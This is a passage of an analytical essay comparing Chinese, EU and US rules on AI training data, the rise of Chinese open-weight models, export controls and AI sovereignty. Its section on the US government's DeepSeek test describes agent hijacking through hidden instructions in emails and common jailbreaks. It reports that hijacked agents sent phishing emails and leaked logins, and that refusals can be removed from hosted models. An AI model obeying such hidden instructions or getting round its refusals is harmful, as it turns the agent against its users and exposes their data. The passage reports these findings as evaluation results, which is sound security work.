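| Legal basis for scraping personal data | Consent or another ground in law | One of six grounds; developers often rely on legitimate interest | No general federal requirement; California relies mainly on opting out |
| Quality of training data | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Personal data must be accurate; wider duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027 | No general duty |
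| Disclosure of training sources | To regulators during inspections | Public summary, including the most-used websites | Public summary in California |
| Removal requests | Providers must handle requests to correct or delete | Rights to correct, delete and object, with exceptions | Rights to correct and delete in California, with exemptions for much public information |

China imposes the broadest duty on data quality, but the EU and California require companies to tell the public more about their training data. A woman whose address a chatbot repeats would still learn little from the summaries companies publish under either set of rules. OpenAI's Californian disclosure groups its data under headings such as public material, partnerships and information from users, so she might learn that the company scrapes the web but not whether it copied her forum post.

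European law may soon move further from the opt-in rule that King and Meinhardt wanted. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed to seek a GDPR amendment that would expressly allow developers to train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on that basis, though its legality is disputed. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). If the amendment passes, European rules on scraping would be looser than the consent requirements that British Columbia and Alberta applied to OpenAI.

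### Sheehan's contrast between vertical and horizontal rules

Matt Sheehan, who contributed to the same DigiChina forum as Meinhardt, called China's approach "vertical" because each regulation targets a particular application of AI. The EU's AI Act is "horizontal", a single law for most uses. In his view, vertical rules can fit a problem precisely, but regulators have to write new ones whenever the technology changes. His example was the Draft Measures, which appeared three months after the deep synthesis provisions took effect and had almost the same scope, but added code and dropped virtual scenes.

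The overlap supports him only in part. The deep synthesis provisions already covered chatbots, but the CAC had written them with fake faces and voices in mind, so it needed different duties on training data and on the truth of what a chatbot writes. A general law can have the same weakness if lawmakers write it with the wrong product in mind, and the AI Act itself has a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

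Sheehan's point about speed is better supported. The CAC reused its filing system and had a draft less than five months after ChatGPT's launch, and the final rules took effect in August 2023. The EU's duty to summarise training data began two years later. The EU has also postponed its main rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The contrast largely disappears for personal data, because the PIPL and the GDPR are both general laws that also apply to AI.

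### The US AI Action Plan

In March 2025, Meinhardt and six Stanford colleagues answered the White House's request for advice on an AI Action Plan. They urged the administration to promote open and scientific innovation and to base AI policy on evidence, according to Stanford HAI. The Trump administration published the plan that July. In *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, Meinhardt, Daniel Zhang, Jennifer King, Andy Haupt and Elena Cryst wrote that the White House favoured market-driven growth and light governance, a departure from the Biden administration's approach. Those priorities left little room for the federal limits on data collection that King and Meinhardt had called for seventeen months earlier.

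## Chinese open-weight models and international AI governance

The AI Action Plan also promoted open-weight models, where Chinese companies were then overtaking American ones. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) examines how those companies caught up and what the spread of their models means for other countries. Meinhardt's four co-authors include Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, and the computer scientists Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning.

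Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or learned parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data, and keep using it even if the developer closes down. Customers of a closed model can only send prompts to the company's servers, and the company can change the model or cut them off. Developers rarely release their training data with the weights, so someone who downloads a Chinese model can't check whose personal information it was trained on.

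Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model, which was so capable and efficient that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. By the end of the year more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing strong open models. Many used a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Kimi K2, from the start-up Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. The design saves computing power, which US export controls on chips had made scarce in China.

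### Downloads and actual use

Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and US developers for 15.8 percent. Meinhardt and her co-authors took these figures from Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). The two shares total only a third, largely because models from individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). The brief also reports a much wider Chinese lead in derivative models, which people make by adapting an existing model. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivatives were based on a Chinese model.

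A download only records that someone copied a file. One company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while another's test software may download the same file every night. The totals are also a poor guide to the flagship models that worry governments. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1 percent, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Counts of derivatives have a similar weakness, since 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has a full picture of adoption, and they asked for data on real deployments.

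The Chinese lead in downloads has grown since then. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 41 percent over roughly the past year, though its method may differ from the one behind the 17.1 percent. Counts of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen also vary. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000, while Hugging Face's autumn report counted just over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

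Research papers provide better evidence of use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use in papers that relied on a single model family. Researchers may not be typical users, but developers seem to be making similar choices. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 percent had a Chinese base, up from 1.2 percent in 2023. These figures come from a South Korean think tank's study, which Ma (2026) reported in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* under the title *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. Chinese models are now a common starting point for developers, but it is still unknown how many people use products built on them.

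### The remaining gap in capability

In December 2025, the best Chinese open models shared first place with closed American ones on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare and rate models' answers. Twenty-two releases from five Chinese labs scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the top American open model. Meinhardt and her co-authors warned that developers can game such rankings and often report their own benchmark results.

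Government tests have since shown a clearer gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private software test CAISI found it well below the earlier Opus 4.6. CAISI had estimated in its May assessment of DeepSeek V4 that the best American models tended to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months.

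The gap between open and closed models appears to be narrowing in cyber skills. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the general gap at two to five months, based on a combined benchmark ranking. Chinese open models are therefore probably some months behind the best closed models, but for many buyers a lower price makes up for that.

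### Why Beijing supports open models, and why it might stop

The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI since its national AI plan of 2017. In a more recent policy, it asks academic institutions to consider counting open-source contributions alongside publications when they evaluate researchers. Abroad, the government presents open models as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed systems. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and its action plan of July 2025 promote open-source AI and shared development across borders.

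DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and seems to have received little or no direct state help before its success. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Meinhardt and colleagues think the state has helped open-model developers more through education, research funding and computing infrastructure than through subsidies, although some local governments now offer those too.

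They also warned that the support might end. The government had cracked down on its technology companies before, starting in late 2020, and DeepSeek's executives reportedly faced travel restrictions. A serious AI accident or a national security threat could lead officials to restrict open models quickly. Commercial pressure could also lead developers to stop releasing open models. Developers give their models away in the hope of selling other services, and nobody knows how well that will pay. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has sold its Qwen 3 Max model only through its own service.

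By mid-2026 Chinese experts were openly discussing restrictions on open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that the legal scholar Chen Bing made in May at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not release technology central to national security. In July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained similar ideas to the public. The commerce ministry also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

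On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

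The draft resembles Chen's middle tier and only partly supports the co-authors' warning. Models already on Hugging Face would stay there, but the developer of a new one might need permission to release it. The effect would depend on which models are on the final list and how readily officials grant the simplified licences.

Beijing also has reasons to keep most releases open. Cheung and Wang argue that open models partly make up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve them and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Open models also help Chinese diplomacy. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to narrow the gap in AI between rich and developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but offering access to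 models instead of loans. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms too. They may not, since a published model does not bind its users to any Chinese rule.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek

Meinhardt and her co-authors were also concerned about safety, relying heavily on a test that CAISI published on 30 September 2025. The test compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models' weights itself instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore apply to the model a user would download.

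The largest differences were in security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the leading US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on login details. In jailbreaking, users word their own requests to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. The Stanford brief mistakenly gives the twelvefold figure for jailbreaking, when NIST reports it for hijacking, but this changes little because the jailbreaking rates also differ by a factor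 of about 12.

DeepSeek's models also did worse than US models on other measures. The best US model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. GPT-5 mini performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 benchmarks but cost 35 percent less on average, so a model with a low list price isn't necessarily cheaper to use. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models. Ticong reports rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the US models.

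The developer Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" versions of open models, called the report a political attack. He pointed out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware, and that a model running on a user's own machine sends nothing to China. He also objected that some of the tests were private and that the comparison left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have shown similar weaknesses. He overlooked gpt-oss, an open-weight model that was in the comparison, but a single open model gives little basis for separating the effects of Chinese development from those of open release. It is also hard to deny that the report was political, since the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI".

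Hartford attributed the jailbreaking results to DeepSeek's low spending on safety training, and CAISI's later work partly supports that explanation. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it answered sensitive biological questions more often than US models did and never refused to help in ten tests of building software attacks. So not all Chinese models share the weaknesses of DeepSeek's 2025 releases, but anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, whichever country it comes from.

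That matters more as the models improve. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on a benchmark that measures how well models can build attacks on a browser component with known flaws. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, according to CAISI. Kimi K3 revived calls in Washington to restrict Chinese AI. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* rejects both a general ban and inaction. Meinhardt and her co-authors had recommended selective cooperation with Chinese labs and regulators, for example on reporting incidents, without sharing sensitive technical knowledge. Their reasoning is sound because a country that cannot recall a published model has a strong interest in how the developers test it before release.

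### When a company outside China downloads a Chinese model

Suppose a hotel chain in Portugal downloads DeepSeek's R1-0528 and runs it on its own servers to answer guests' questions. The Interim Measures cover services to the public in mainland China, so the chain does not need a security assessment or an algorithm filing. DeepSeek can't see the guests' messages or switch the model off. The GDPR applies to the guests' personal data, as it would with an American model.

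Chinese law could still apply to the chain if it sought customers in China. The Interim Measures would apply if it offered the chatbot to the public there. Article 3 of the PIPL also covers foreign companies that handle the personal information of people in China in order to sell to them, wherever the servers are.

The Chinese content rules have a less direct effect. DeepSeek also serves users in China, so it has reason to train political limits into the model, as Triolo expected. The chain gets these limits when it downloads the weights, but not any filters on DeepSeek's website. Guests won't notice the limits when they ask about breakfast, but if they ask about Taiwan, the model may refuse to answer or give the official Chinese position. The chain can train the model further to change this, and Meinhardt and colleagues cite investigations that found such restrictions fairly easy to remove.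 However, slanted answers are harder to find than refusals, and careless retraining could also weaken the model's resistance to dangerous requests.

The security weaknesses also remain. If the chain lets the model read emails and change bookings, a hidden instruction in one guest's message might make it reveal another guest's details. The chain would have to add its own safeguards, such as staff approval for changes.

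Many companies would find it easier to use DeepSeek's own service, but DeepSeek would then control the guests' data, which may travel to China, where the government could gain access to it. Using a trusted cloud provider in Europe would avoid most of that risk but make the chain dependent on that provider. Huawei already sells cloud services with DeepSeek's models in South Africa and other African countries, so customers there may use an open model and still depend on a Chinese company to run it.

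### AI sovereignty and interdependence

Many governments now want "AI sovereignty", but they mean different things by it, as Pava, Meinhardt, Cryst and Landay point out in Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026). In the "harder" sense, a country builds its whole AI supply chain at home, from chips to applications. In the "softer" sense, it accepts foreign suppliers but keeps some strategic control over them. A government's goals can also conflict. For example, a rule that keeps data inside the country may make regulation easier but hinder international research.

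They argue for interdependence starting with cost, since hardly any country could afford to build the whole supply chain. A government should therefore decide why it wants more control and which part of the chain that requires, then build or buy accordingly. For example, it might keep a small national computing reserve for emergencies and rent the rest of its computing power abroad. The aim is to be able to choose its dependencies and change them later.

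*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, July 2026) examined what companies sell as AI sovereignty. It found that Nvidia had "AI factories", ready-made computing centres, in 25 countries and that OpenAI had 18 national partnerships. Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer cloud services with extra local controls. In France, Bleu, a joint venture of French companies, runs Microsoft's cloud technology under French control to protect data from American legal demands. Such products can keep data in the country and give local developers their first access to powerful chips, but they also tend to tie the buyer more closely to an American supplier. Smaller local rivals usually depend on foreign chips or models too. Open-weight models reduce dependence on the model's developer, but running them at scale still usually requires foreign hardware.

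The case against managed interdependence is that the weaker party may have little control over the relationship. US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI shelved a British data centre project on its own initiative. Meinhardt and colleagues concede that the strongest rivals to the big American suppliers are also American, so changing supplier would not protect a country from decisions made in Washington. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds that companies selling sovereignty may end up defining it on their own terms. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is stricter about sensitive work and would effectively exclude non-European cloud operators from it, according to Tech Policy Press. For other work it mainly requires local data storage, which is close to the mixture the Stanford researchers recommend.

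These objections justify domestic capacity for essential services, but not trying to make everything at home. Even the EU has no domestic cloud industry that could replace the American one at scale. The July brief is less useful to a government choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, because the five large companies it examines are all American. Stanford HAI has received money from four of them (Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business), and Landay consults for Google. The brief discloses these ties and states that its authors worked independently. It also criticises these companies, so obvious favouritism is unlikely, but a buyer would still need a comparable study of Huawei and Alibaba.
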